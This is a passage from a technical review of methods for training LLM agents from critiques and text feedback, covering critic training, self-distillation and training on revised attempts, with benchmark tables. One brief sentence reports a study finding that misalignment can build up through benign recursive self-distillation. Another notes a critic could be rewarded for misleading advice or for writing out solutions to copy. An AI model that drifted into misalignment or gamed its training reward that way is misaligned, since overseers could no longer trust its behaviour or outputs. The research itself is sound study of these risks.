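On four sets of Python exercises, Text2Grad solved 66.1% on average, compared with 62.5% for PPO. When GPT-4o labelled phrases without writing out its reasoning first, the average fell to 59.2%, so writing the reasoning first seems to improve the labels. The PPO baseline learned from a reward model's single score, not from test results, so the comparison doesn't show that phrase-level penalties work better than training on test results.

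On a summarisation task, labelling about 70% of the tokens instead of the usual 30% or so lowered a measure of overlap with human summaries from 0.291 to 0.196. Many of the extra labels fell on words that carried little meaning. Like CAPO, Text2Grad has been tried on single answers but not on agent trajectories.

### How critics are trained

A critic judges whether the work is correct and suggests improvements. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that training a critic to suggest better improvements doesn't reliably make it better at judging correctness. In the paper's setup, a frozen model answers a mathematics problem, the critic judges the answer and gives advice, and the model answers again.

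When the critic's reward depended only on whether the second answer was correct, the critic became too cautious. It spoiled fewer correct answers but didn't fix enough wrong ones. A reward that favoured turning wrong answers into correct ones made the critic too willing to encourage changes, even to answers that were already correct. In both cases, the critic got better at recognising one type of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at recognising the other.

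Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the true result and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 1 if the revised answer is correct, plus 0.2 if its verdict on the original answer was right. A penalty in the second stage keeps the critic close to its first-stage version.

With Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH benchmark, verdict accuracy rose from 67.6% for a critic that had only imitated examples to 85.2% after both stages. The accuracy of the revised answers rose from 51.8% to 58.4%, while the model without a critic scored 45.7%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered verdict accuracy from 82.8% to 77.7%.

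*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) presents Caddie, a method that trains a critic to advise an agent in the middle of a task, without using a verdict. A frozen agent works up to a randomly chosen step, where the critic writes 16 critiques. The agent finishes the task once with each critique, and the outcome is that critique's reward. A variant of GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the critic.

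The trained critic raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 21.6% to 46.9% on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions where the relevant passages are supplied mixed in with others. With an untrained critic based on the same model, the success rate was 23.3%. In AlfWorld, a critic trained on that task raised success from 23.8% to 49.7%.

Caddie produces advice, not scores, so these gains don't show how well it would grade turns. A false statement that happens to send the agent in the right direction earns the full reward. Polezhaev and colleagues also warn that on self-contained problems, the critic could write out the solution for the agent to copy. The training rewards useful guidance only if the agent has to keep calling tools.

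### Critics that go stale

A critic trained on an early version of an agent may be less useful later. Early in training, the agent may not run any tests, and general advice helps. Later, it may run the tests but miss a case such as the empty string, and it needs more specific advice. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ECHO, a method that trains the critic and the agent together.

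The agent makes one attempt, the critic writes eight critiques of it, and the agent tries again with each critique in its prompt. GRPO updates the agent on the scores of the new attempts. It also updates the critic, whose reward for raising the score from $s_o$ to $s_r$ is

$$\ln\left(\frac{1 - s_o + 0.1}{1 - s_r + 0.1}\right).$$

This reward is larger for improvements near the maximum score of 1, which are harder to find. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29, while going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05.

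To test for staleness, Li, Jiang and colleagues froze the critic and left everything else the same. The scores for Qwen3-4B were:

| Task | GRPO | ECHO with a frozen critic | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| AlfWorld | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| DeepSearch (web-style question answering) | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

Freezing the critic lowered scores by about 8 points on average, and on AlfWorld and ScienceWorld the frozen critic did worse than no critic. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored below GRPO only on ScienceWorld.

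These results are weaker evidence for staleness than they seem, because the frozen critic was apparently never trained. Its lower scores could come from lack of skill as well as from a mismatch with the improving agent. A cleaner test would train a critic alongside an early agent and then freeze it.

Other evidence supports the idea more directly. On WebShop, the version with the frozen critic did well at first but fell behind later. Li, Jiang and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose failed attempts from early, middle and late in training, and the most common causes of failure changed in all four environments. For the critic that kept learning, the share of critiques on WebShop that gave only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%, and the share that identified precise errors rose from 13% to 42%.

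### How often critics are wrong

Several teams have compared verdicts with human labels or known results. *ParaAgent* (2026) reports one such comparison. It trains agents to take actions in parallel and uses a language model to judge their answers.

| Critic or judge | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *ParaAgent*, Qwen3-235B | human labels for 100 trajectories | 89% on quality, 83% on faithfulness, 81% on utility |
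| *CriticSearch*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | human labels for the turns of 20 trajectories | about 80% |
| *Text2Grad*, Llama 3.1 8B | human checks of phrase labels | 82% to 94%, depending on the task |
| *Critique-RL*, Qwen2.5-7B | true correctness of mathematics answers | 78% to 90%, depending on the benchmark |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows, and some may overstate the critic's accuracy. *ParaAgent* used reference trajectories, which are probably mostly good, so a judge that approved everything might also have scored well. Text2Grad's critic looks weaker when compared with the GPT-4o labels it learned from. Of the tokens that the critic marked as poor, GPT-4o had also marked 84% on code and 46% on general questions.

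An accuracy of 80% is also less useful than it sounds when bad turns are rare. Suppose an attempt has 64 turns, one of which is bad, and the critic has a 20% chance of mislabeling each turn. It will flag about 13 sound turns on average, so more than nine in ten of its flags will be wrong, and it will miss the bad turn a fifth of the time.

TARL's limit of one major error per attempt reduces this problem. CAPO's strictest vote requires all four critiques to agree. If the critiques made independent errors, this vote would almost eliminate false flags but catch the bad turn only 41% of the time. Four critiques from the same model are unlikely to make independent errors.

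The same concern applies when a model judges its own work. A model that overlooks the empty string while editing may overlook it again while reviewing. This may have happened in the Caddie experiments, where Kimi K3's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 38.6% to 30.2% when it took advice from an untrained critic based on the same model. But the critic may just have given poor advice, since it also lowered the success rate of a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 46.6% to 41.1%.

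Running code gives a critic evidence that doesn't depend on its own judgement. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains judges to run code while they assess an answer. These judges beat text-only judges by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and up to 7.7% when comparing pairs.

A critic that is given the outcome may also mistake bad luck for a bad decision. If a correct repair of the date parser fails because of a flaky test, a critic told only that the attempt failed may report a fault in turn 3 that didn't exist. ECHO increases this risk by instructing the critic to accept the official score without question and to point out only problems. TARL's critic can conclude that a failed attempt contained no major error. Tan and colleagues report that this was rare and often happened because the simulated customer gave unclear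 or invented replies.

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the critic only to pick a suspicious part of the trajectory. New continuations in the environment then determine how much credit or blame that part gets. If the critic picks the edit in turn 3 but the edit was sound, most continuations should succeed and the critic's mistake should do little harm.

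Verdicts can also conflict with the critic's comments. A critic might write that turn 3 drops the empty string, but give the −1 to turn 4, where a better test would have caught the mistake. The trainer uses only the label, so it penalises the wrong turn. Wang and colleagues check whether quoted phrases occur in the answer and find that fewer than 2.5% are missing, but an exact quotation may still not contain the fault that the critique describes.

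The first stage of Critique-RL rewards a critic for its verdict alone, so a critic that rejects a wrong answer for a mistaken reason gets the same reward as one that finds the actual error.

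## Can a critique change the policy without becoming a score?

Self-distillation can use a critique to change the policy without the trainer turning it into a label or the critic giving a number. The trainer puts the critique in the model's prompt, and how strongly training adjusts each token's probability depends on how much the critique changed it.

### One attempt, two sets of probabilities

In January 2026, Hübotter and colleagues presented self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). The policy answers a question $x$ with a text $y$, and the environment returns feedback $f$, such as an error message. The same model then recomputes the probability of each token in $y$ with $f$ in its prompt. The model with $f$ in its prompt is called the *teacher*, and the model without it is called the *student*. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

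The loss adds up the divergence between the two at every position:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and sg ("stop-gradient") means the training code treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise, training could also lower the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

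The gradient of this loss is a policy gradient in which every candidate token $v$ has its own advantage:

$$\hat{A}_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

GRPO's advantage, $R_i - \mu$, is the same for every token in an attempt.

In turn 3 of the failed date-parser attempt, the agent wrote code that takes the first character of the text, when it could have written `if` to check for an empty string. Suppose the student gives the wrong token a probability of 0.40 and `if` a probability of 0.10. When the prompt includes the error from the hidden tests, these become 0.05 and 0.55. The wrong token's advantage is then $\ln(0.05/0.40) \approx -2.1$, and that of `if` is $\ln(0.55/0.10) \approx +1.7$. With GRPO, every token in this attempt got an advantage of −0.25. With SDPO, the tokens in the changelog entry get an advantage of about zero if the error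 message hardly affects their probabilities.

SDPO can make `if` more likely even though the agent never wrote it, because the method compares teacher and student on the 100 most likely tokens at each position. Unlike Text2Grad, it can therefore respond to a missing check. The update weights each candidate by the student's own probability, so it pushes the wrong token down ($0.40 \times -2.1 \approx -0.83$) more strongly than it pushes `if` up ($0.10 \times 1.7 \approx 0.17$).

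In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returned all the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With that sentence in the prompt, the model lowered its probabilities mainly for the code that sets the end of the range, although the prompt contained no solution.

The student's accuracy depends on the teacher's weights and prompt. The weights are usually a slow-moving average of the student's. When the teacher used the student's latest weights instead, accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged, whereas the averaged teacher led to 49.3%. The teacher's prompt leaves out the failed attempt, which appears only as the text to be scored. Adding the attempt to the prompt biased the teacher towards the original answer, and the trained student's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%.

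### Results on single answers

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

Error messages account for only part of this gain. If another attempt in the group solved the problem, the teacher's prompt includes that solution. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with solutions alone and 48.3% with both. Hübotter and colleagues also averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, which leaves one number per attempt, as in GRPO. This version beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so the extra information helped even without token-level detail.

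SDPO can learn before the model has solved a problem, when GRPO's advantages are all zero. Hübotter and colleagues trained separately on each of nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, even in 64 tries. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. On most of these problems, the initial teacher couldn't produce a solution either, but its probabilities were still good enough to improve the student gradually.

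Weaker models benefit less because they use feedback less effectively. SDPO beat GRPO only slightly on the smaller Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing 90% GRPO advantage with 10% SDPO advantage helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

These were mostly single-answer tasks. Even the "tool use" benchmark required only the right tool call in response to a request. GRPO beat SDPO on that benchmark with one of the two models, 65.0% to 62.1%. Hübotter and colleagues left long agent tasks to future work.

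### Hints for single turns

Feedback on an agent often concerns one turn in a trajectory of hundreds. In training Composer 2.5, Cursor inserts a short hint into the context of the faulty turn and uses the model with the hint as the teacher for the model without it. If the agent calls a missing tool and gets the error "Tool not found", the hint can be a reminder that lists the available tools. The hint lowers the teacher's probability of calling the wrong tool and raises its probability of calling a valid one. The distillation loss applies only to that turn, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole trajectory.

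For the date parser, a hint such as "Remember that the text can be empty" would go before turn 3 and leave the useful test run in turn 2 unchanged. Cursor also used hints to change coding style and how the model communicates. Cursor's post doesn't report the hints' effect separately, so it isn't clear how much they contributed to Composer 2.5's improvement.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates scores and hints separately and together. After each turn, a judge model reads what happened next, such as a user's reply or a tool's output. It rates the turn good, bad or neutral several times, and the majority rating becomes the score used as the reward. If the reply contains a usable correction, the judge also writes a hint. For example, "you should have checked the file first" produces a score and a hint, while "thanks, looks good" produces only a score. The training loss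 is the sum of a GRPO loss on the scores and a distillation loss on the hints.

A vague hint can make the teacher's probabilities very different from the student's, which destabilises training. OpenClaw-RL therefore generates several hints and chooses the one whose teacher shares the most top-ranked tokens with the student. It also limits each log-ratio to a fixed range, which is −1 to +1 in the main experiment, so the −2.1 and +1.7 from the date-parser example would become −1 and +1.

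The experiment simulated a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a preference that the agent had to learn. It counted the sessions before the agent's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row. When the three users shared one model, the combined method needed 10.3 sessions on average, scores alone needed 14.1 and hints alone needed 29.7. Hints were much less frequent than scores, which may explain why the agent learned slowly from hints alone.

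With a separate model for each user, the combined method took 15.0 sessions, almost the same as two memory tools that leave the weights unchanged (15.1 each). The preferences were simple, such as avoiding bold text or writing at least 100 tokens. In a test with a larger model, choosing hints at random raised the combined method's average from 12.5 sessions to 16.1, slightly worse than the 15.8 sessions with scores alone. Wang, Chen and colleagues also report better training curves than with outcome rewards alone on multi-turn tool use, which is closer to ordinary agent work.

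### When the teacher has a full demonstration

More information in the teacher's prompt can make the agent worse. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the retail customer-service tasks of τ-bench. At every turn, the teacher's prompt contained a complete successful attempt at the same task by another model. Training cut the agent's success rate from 27.2% to 22.5%. The same method also lowered success on airline tasks and WebShop, and on all three sets of tasks with a 30-billion-parameter model. Each result comes from one training run, but all six were worse than the untrained model's.

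The demonstration changes what the teacher's probabilities measure. Suppose the demonstration opens the parser and then runs the tests, while the student runs the tests first. Both orders are sensible, but the demonstration raises the teacher's probability of opening the parser next, so training discourages the student's test run. The teacher may also favour an action that made sense in the demonstration but doesn't fit the student's situation.

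The proposed remedy, HINT, instead gives the teacher a critique of each turn. After the attempt, the policy reads its whole trajectory and the outcome, and writes a short diagnosis of each turn, sometimes with a corrected action. For turn 3, for example, the teacher gets the history up to that turn, the environment's reply to it, the final outcome and the diagnosis of turn 3, but not the later turns.

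Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tried other ways of training on the same diagnoses. In one version, the agent imitated the corrected actions. In another, the difference between teacher and student became a single reward for the turn. The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3-4B:

| Training method | τ-bench retail | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.2 | 21.8 |
| Imitating the corrected actions | 29.1 | 46.7 |
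| One reward per turn from the diagnoses | 31.4 | 60.1 |
| GRPO without diagnoses | 33.2 | 65.0 |
| HINT | 34.9 | 68.8 |

This is fairly direct evidence that turning a critique into a number loses useful information, although only GRPO and HINT have results from more than one run. HINT's lead over GRPO on the retail tasks is small, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, but HINT needed one rollout per task instead of eight and about half the GPU time.

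The diagnoses also moved the update toward the source of the mistake. In one attempt, the agent invented a customer's name instead of asking for it, looked the name up and got "user not found". With only that error in the prompt, the teacher diverged from the agent mainly on the customer's name. With the diagnosis, it diverged on the choice of tool. Across all turns where the agent used the wrong tool, the tool name's share of the total divergence rose from 2.2% to 37.6%.

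One author checked 75 diagnoses and found 59% correct, 9% partly correct, and the rest wrong or useless. A wrong diagnosis does less damage in the teacher's prompt than it would if the model were trained to imitate it, because in the prompt it only shifts the probabilities for one turn. But HINT can't help with mistakes that the model still fails to recognise afterwards, such as an overlooked empty-string bug.

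In *When Privileged Guidance Misaligns*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) directly measured the problem with demonstrations in ALFWorld's household tasks. They took useful actions from successful attempts and compared the probabilities the teacher assigned to them with and without a reference solution. The reference raised the average log-probability per token by 0.017 when its next step fitted the agent's situation, and lowered it by 0.052 when none of its steps did. The difference between these two effects is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.012 to 0.153.

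The method distils only on turns where the reference fits. On the other turns, the agent learns from GRPO alone. With Qwen3-1.7B, success in ALFWorld was 71.7% with GRPO alone, 74.6% with GRPO plus the full reference at every turn, and 86.5% when distillation was limited to turns where the reference fit. Using the full reference at every turn didn't hurt on average here, perhaps because the outcome reward corrected some of the teacher's bad advice. In the τ-bench experiment, the agent learned only from the demonstration, with no outcome reward to correct it.

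The matching rule needs a description of the agent's situation, which in ALFWorld is the agent's location, what it is carrying and the state of the relevant objects. A software repository can differ from a reference solution in many more ways, so it would be harder to decide when the reference applies.

A reflection can also guide a new attempt, which then becomes the training target. In *SRPO*, Liu, Shi and colleagues had a model summarise the errors in its finished trajectories, then distilled the attempts it made with those summaries. They report 31.2% on SWE-Bench-Lite, a benchmark of real software issues.

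### A teacher that doesn't need to look

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation for mathematics, describes another bias in teachers with privileged information. A model that has the solution in its prompt has less reason to hesitate, so it gives lower probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe". Training then teaches the student to stop hesitating too, even though the student still has to find the answer. In one study cited in the review, this lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms.

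An agent could lose useful actions in the same way. If the teacher's prompt already gives the cause of the date-parser bug, running the tests in turn 2 may seem pointless. But the student needs to run them because it has no other way to find the bug.

The bias depends on the form of the feedback. Robert and Qader report a mathematics experiment by Kara and Ersoy, in which a critic copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Training with this critique scored 5.3 points higher than training with the reference solution. The reference solution changed the teacher's probabilities throughout the answer, including the correct parts, while the critique changed them mainly where the student made a mistake.

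Self-distillation can also reduce the variety of a model's solutions. In another experiment that Robert and Qader cite, it raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 tries from 83.6% to 78.5%. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. When the teacher's demonstrations are the model's own correct answers, training favours answers that those demonstrations make more likely. Common solutions appear more often as demonstrations, so they gain at the expense of rare ones that are equally correct.

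### A better teacher can make the student worse

Self-distillation assumes that the model performs better with feedback than without it. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that even when this is true, a small update may not improve the student.

The divergence in SDPO's basic loss is called *reverse KL*, which averages the log-ratio between student and teacher over the student's outputs. For a small, idealised step of size $\eta$, the average reward changes from $J(\theta)$ to

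$$J(\theta') \approx J(\theta) - \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r\,\ell] - \mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]\big), \qquad \ell(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_T(y),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $r(y)$ is the reward for output $y$, and the averages are over the student's outputs. The term in brackets is the covariance of the reward and the log-ratio $\ell$. It is positive when the outputs that the student favours more than the teacher does tend to have high rewards. In that case, the update lowers the average reward.

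Agrawal and colleagues give an example with three possible actions. The last two columns show the first-order change per unit of step size, for reverse KL and for the cross-entropy loss that they propose instead:

| Action | Reward | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Change, reverse KL | Change, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.13 | +0.25 |
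| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.52 | +0.15 |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

The teacher is better than the student on average but gives the mediocre action very little probability. The ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's is therefore large for that action, and a reverse KL update strongly reduces the student's probability of choosing it. Most of that probability moves to the bad action, so the student's average reward falls.

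Something similar happens at the token in turn 3 of the date-parser attempt. Suppose the probability of all the other tokens together falls from 0.50 to 0.40 when the feedback is in the prompt. Their advantage is −0.22, which is above the average of −0.77 over all tokens. Because probabilities must add up to one, tokens with above-average advantages gain probability. The first reverse-KL step therefore raises the other tokens' probability, even though the teacher lowered it.

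The three-action example concerns only a small step. If the teacher stays fixed and the student can match it exactly, the student eventually reaches the teacher's higher reward with continued training. SDPO's teacher changes during training, so that argument doesn't apply. In practice, SDPO also uses a symmetric measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, to make training more stable. In the same example, the first step with this measure still lowers the average reward, but only by about 0.02 per unit of step size.

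### Early choices and their later effects

The second objection is that SDPO's gradient gives an early token no credit or blame for later disagreement between the student and the teacher. An early token affects which situations the student reaches later, and so how much it will disagree with the teacher there. The gradient omits this effect because SDPO differentiates the disagreement at each token while treating the text before it as fixed.

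Agrawal and colleagues show the effect in a problem with two successive choices, each among $a$, $b$ and $c$. The reward is 1 if the first choice is $b$ and 0 otherwise. The student initially gives each option a probability of one third, as does the teacher on the first choice. After $a$, the teacher strongly favors one of the remaining options, and the student's restricted form can't match this preference. After $b$ or $c$, the student and teacher agree.

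Token-by-token matching finds no disagreement at the first choice, so the student keeps choosing $b$ a third of the time and earns a reward of 1/3. The full gradient also accounts for the disagreement that follows $a$. It lowers the probability of $a$ to 1/5, which raises both the probability of $b$ and the reward to 2/5.

The example proves that ignoring later effects can reduce reward, but not that including them always helps. Here the teacher earns only 1/3, and the student does better because the reward happens to be on $b$. If the reward were on $a$, the full gradient would lower the student's reward from 1/3 to 1/5.

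Early turns can still get credit in SDPO if the feedback changes the teacher's probabilities on those turns. A critique that explains why a particular search in turn 1 didn't help can directly lower the probability of that search. The objection matters most when the feedback, such as an error message from turn 40, doesn't connect the early choice to its later effects.

### The cross-entropy remedy

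Agrawal and colleagues call their method DistIL, short for distributional imitation learning. It builds on DAgger, an older algorithm in which an expert shows the right action in situations that the learner has reached by itself. At each token, DistIL minimises the cross-entropy

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_T(v \mid x, f, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which weights each candidate by the teacher's probability. A small step then moves the student's probabilities straight towards the teacher's. If the teacher's average reward is higher by $\Delta$, the student's rises by about $\eta\Delta$. The proof assumes that the student keeps reaching the same situations and that its weights can represent the required change.

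DistIL also adds a term for later effects:

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla H_t + \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \sum_{k>t} H_k\right]$$

The second sum makes a token less likely if high cross-entropy follows it. The code averages the later values instead of summing them, so that long answers don't get larger penalties. Cross-entropy is also high when the teacher's distribution is spread over many tokens, even if the student's distribution matches it exactly. An agent could therefore lose credit for a useful step that leaves many reasonable next moves.

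The results, in percent, are mostly better than SDPO's:

| Task | Model | GRPO | SDPO | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, average of four subjects | Qwen3-8B | 71.1 | 73.0 | 76.1 |
| Science questions, average of four subjects | Olmo 3 7B | 62.7 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Qwen3-8B | 40.5 | 46.7 | 48.2 |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 50.3 | 49.6 | 55.3 |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 66.9 | 68.3 | 71.1 |

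In the mathematics runs, the models trained on 738 very hard problems with reference solutions as feedback. Under GRPO they learned nothing because every attempt failed. An AIME exam has only 30 questions, and Agrawal and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, so small differences in AIME scores mean little. On LiveCodeBench, DistIL's 48.2% is close to the 48.8% that Hübotter and colleagues reported for SDPO under different sampling settings. The science results are the strongest evidence. In a separate test on one science subject, removing the term for later effects made training noisier and the results worse. None of the experiments involved an agent working over many turns.

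Agrawal and colleagues also raise their first objection against OPSD, a method similar to SDPO that gives the teacher a reference solution. They describe its loss as a Jensen–Shannon divergence in their theory but as forward KL in their mathematics experiments. Robert and Qader also describe it as forward KL. Forward KL differs from cross-entropy only by the teacher's entropy, which the student can't change at a given token. With forward KL, OPSD's first step is therefore the same as DistIL's, so the second objection still applies but the first doesn't.

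### Does the teacher agree with the reward?

Later papers suggest that changing the divergence solves only part of the problem. In the three-action example, cross-entropy still makes the bad action more likely, because the teacher favours it. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) instead weights the teacher's actions by their estimated advantage for the student. In the example, the bad action's advantage is $0 - 0.275 = -0.275$, so this weighting would push its probability down, whatever the teacher prefers.

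*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) derives a condition under which the choice of method wouldn't matter. If the teacher's probability for each output is proportional to the student's probability times $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ a constant, then the log-ratio between teacher and student is $R/\beta$ plus a constant. This ratio ranks outputs exactly as the reward does, so imitation, self-distillation and the ordinary policy gradient all push the policy in the same direction. The three-action teacher is far from this ideal because it lowers the probability of the mediocre action and raises that of the bad one, and a critique doesn't guarantee a teacher close to the ideal.

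Another response is to use the teacher only when rewards give no signal. *I-SDPO* (2026) applies self-distillation to groups in which every attempt fails and GRPO to the rest. On science questions, this reached higher final accuracy than SDPO alone. The paper also compares forward KL, reverse KL and an equal mixture, and concludes that balancing the two directions doesn't by itself remove the mismatch between teacher and reward.

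It is also unclear how much self-distillation damages a model's other abilities. Hübotter and colleagues found that training on programming problems lowered average scores on unrelated tests from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found the opposite ranking when models learned several tasks in succession: SDPO improved quickly and then collapsed. It argues that matching a teacher can move a model further from its starting point than is needed to reach the same success rate. Repeated rounds of self-distillation may also carry a safety risk. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studies a model that keeps learning from outputs it produced after seeing feedback, and finds that misalignment can build up even when the process is benign.

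## What is gained by training on critiques and revised attempts?

Self-distillation rescores tokens the agent has already written. Other methods train on text produced after the attempt, which can be a revised attempt or the critique itself.

### Why practice at revising barely helps the first attempt

Song, Chen and colleagues found that when ordinary GRPO rewards both a first attempt and a revision written after a critique, it mostly teaches the model to revise. Let $x_0$ be the original prompt, and let $x_1$ be the revision prompt, which contains $x_0$, the failed attempt and the critique. The policy gradient for a successful revision $y_1$ raises $\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1)$, but in ordinary use the model sees only $x_0$.

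If a critique points out a missing check in a date parser and the revision adds it, the training update makes the model more likely to add the check after a similar critique. The tokens of the first attempt are still trained only on a numerical reward.

The reward may also give the model little incentive to be right the first time. In these experiments, the conversation normally ends after a correct answer. If the trainer doesn't discount later rewards, a correct first answer and a failure followed by a correct revision both earn a total of 1.

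*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) similarly reports that agents' gains came mainly from carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors. Their single actions were not consistently better, and their advantage over the untrained model could shrink or reverse when they had fewer turns.

In *Progress-SQL* (2026), by contrast, a model trained to write database queries over several turns with diagnostic feedback made fewer structural errors in its first query, which it wrote without feedback. But rewards alone can also improve first attempts, so this result doesn't show how much the feedback contributed.

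### Training the first attempt on the revision

Song, Chen and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF). One version trains the model to produce the revision in response to the original prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1)}\left[(R(y_1) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)\right]$$

How much the model learns depends heavily on the baseline $b$. GRPO would normally use the average reward of the revisions in the group. If each revision succeeds with probability $p$, all $N$ revisions get the same reward with probability $p^N + (1-p)^N$, and every advantage is then zero. With groups of eight, this happens in about 66% of groups at a 95% success rate and about 92% at a 99% success rate. The model would therefore learn less as the critiques improved, even if its first attempts still usually failed.

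RLTF uses the average reward of the first attempts instead. If two of eight first attempts succeed, $b$ is 0.25, and a correct revision gets an advantage of +0.75 even when all eight revisions are correct. The updates shrink only as the first attempts become reliable. Song, Chen and colleagues also considered subtracting the reward of each revision's own first attempt. That is usually noisier, and it gives a correct revision zero advantage whenever the first attempt was also correct.

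The revisions come from a model that has seen the critique, so an exact policy gradient would also multiply each revision's term by $\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)/\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1)$ to correct for this. On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, the two probabilities differed by an average of 142 on a natural-log scale, or a factor of about $10^{62}$. Clipped versions of the correction made training unstable, so RLTF leaves it out, which introduces some bias.

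### Training the model to predict the critique

The other version of RLTF keeps the ordinary GRPO training on both attempts and adds a second task, in which the model learns to predict the critic's comment token by token from the question and its own attempt.

Song, Chen and colleagues argue that training a model to predict critiques improves the internal representations it also uses to answer, although it doesn't directly teach the model a better answer. When only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts succeed, reliably estimating even one component of the reward gradient takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts, whereas every failed attempt comes with a critique. Their proof covers a simplified model early in training, with a fixed set of attempts.

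The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B as the learner and Qwen3-235B as the critic. The puzzles were Knights and Knaves (working out who is lying), Binary Matrix (finding each cell's distance to the nearest zero) and Shortest Path. MATH500 consists of competition problems, and its row shows results after training on the DAPO problem set. The table gives accuracy in percent, for first attempts except in the column marked "revision":

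| Task | GRPO, no critiques | GRPO with critiques | GRPO with critiques, revision | RLTF, training on revisions | RLTF, predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3 | 35.2 | 63.6 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 69.2 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

On three of these tasks, adding critiques to GRPO did not improve first attempts over GRPO without critiques. It clearly did on Binary Matrix. The untrained model solved only 0.1% of those puzzles, so the revisions may have given it the first correct answers it could learn from.

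RLTF's gains were large on the puzzles and modest in mathematics. In story writing, a language-model judge gave scores of 8.8 out of 10 after training on revisions, 8.4 after training to predict critiques, and 6.8 after GRPO without critiques. Training on revisions worked less well when Song, Chen and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct.

A critic with about 30 times as many parameters as the learner can also supply knowledge that the learner lacks. In one published example, the critique of a mathematics answer corrects an addition, which gives the learner the final answer.

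### Mixing first attempts with revisions

In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first looked at the questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong in all four tries after ordinary GRPO training, about 29% of its training questions. When a prompt told the model that its answer was wrong, it corrected its answers to 7% of these questions. Adding the right final answer to the prompt didn't help, but step-by-step critiques raised the share to 55%.

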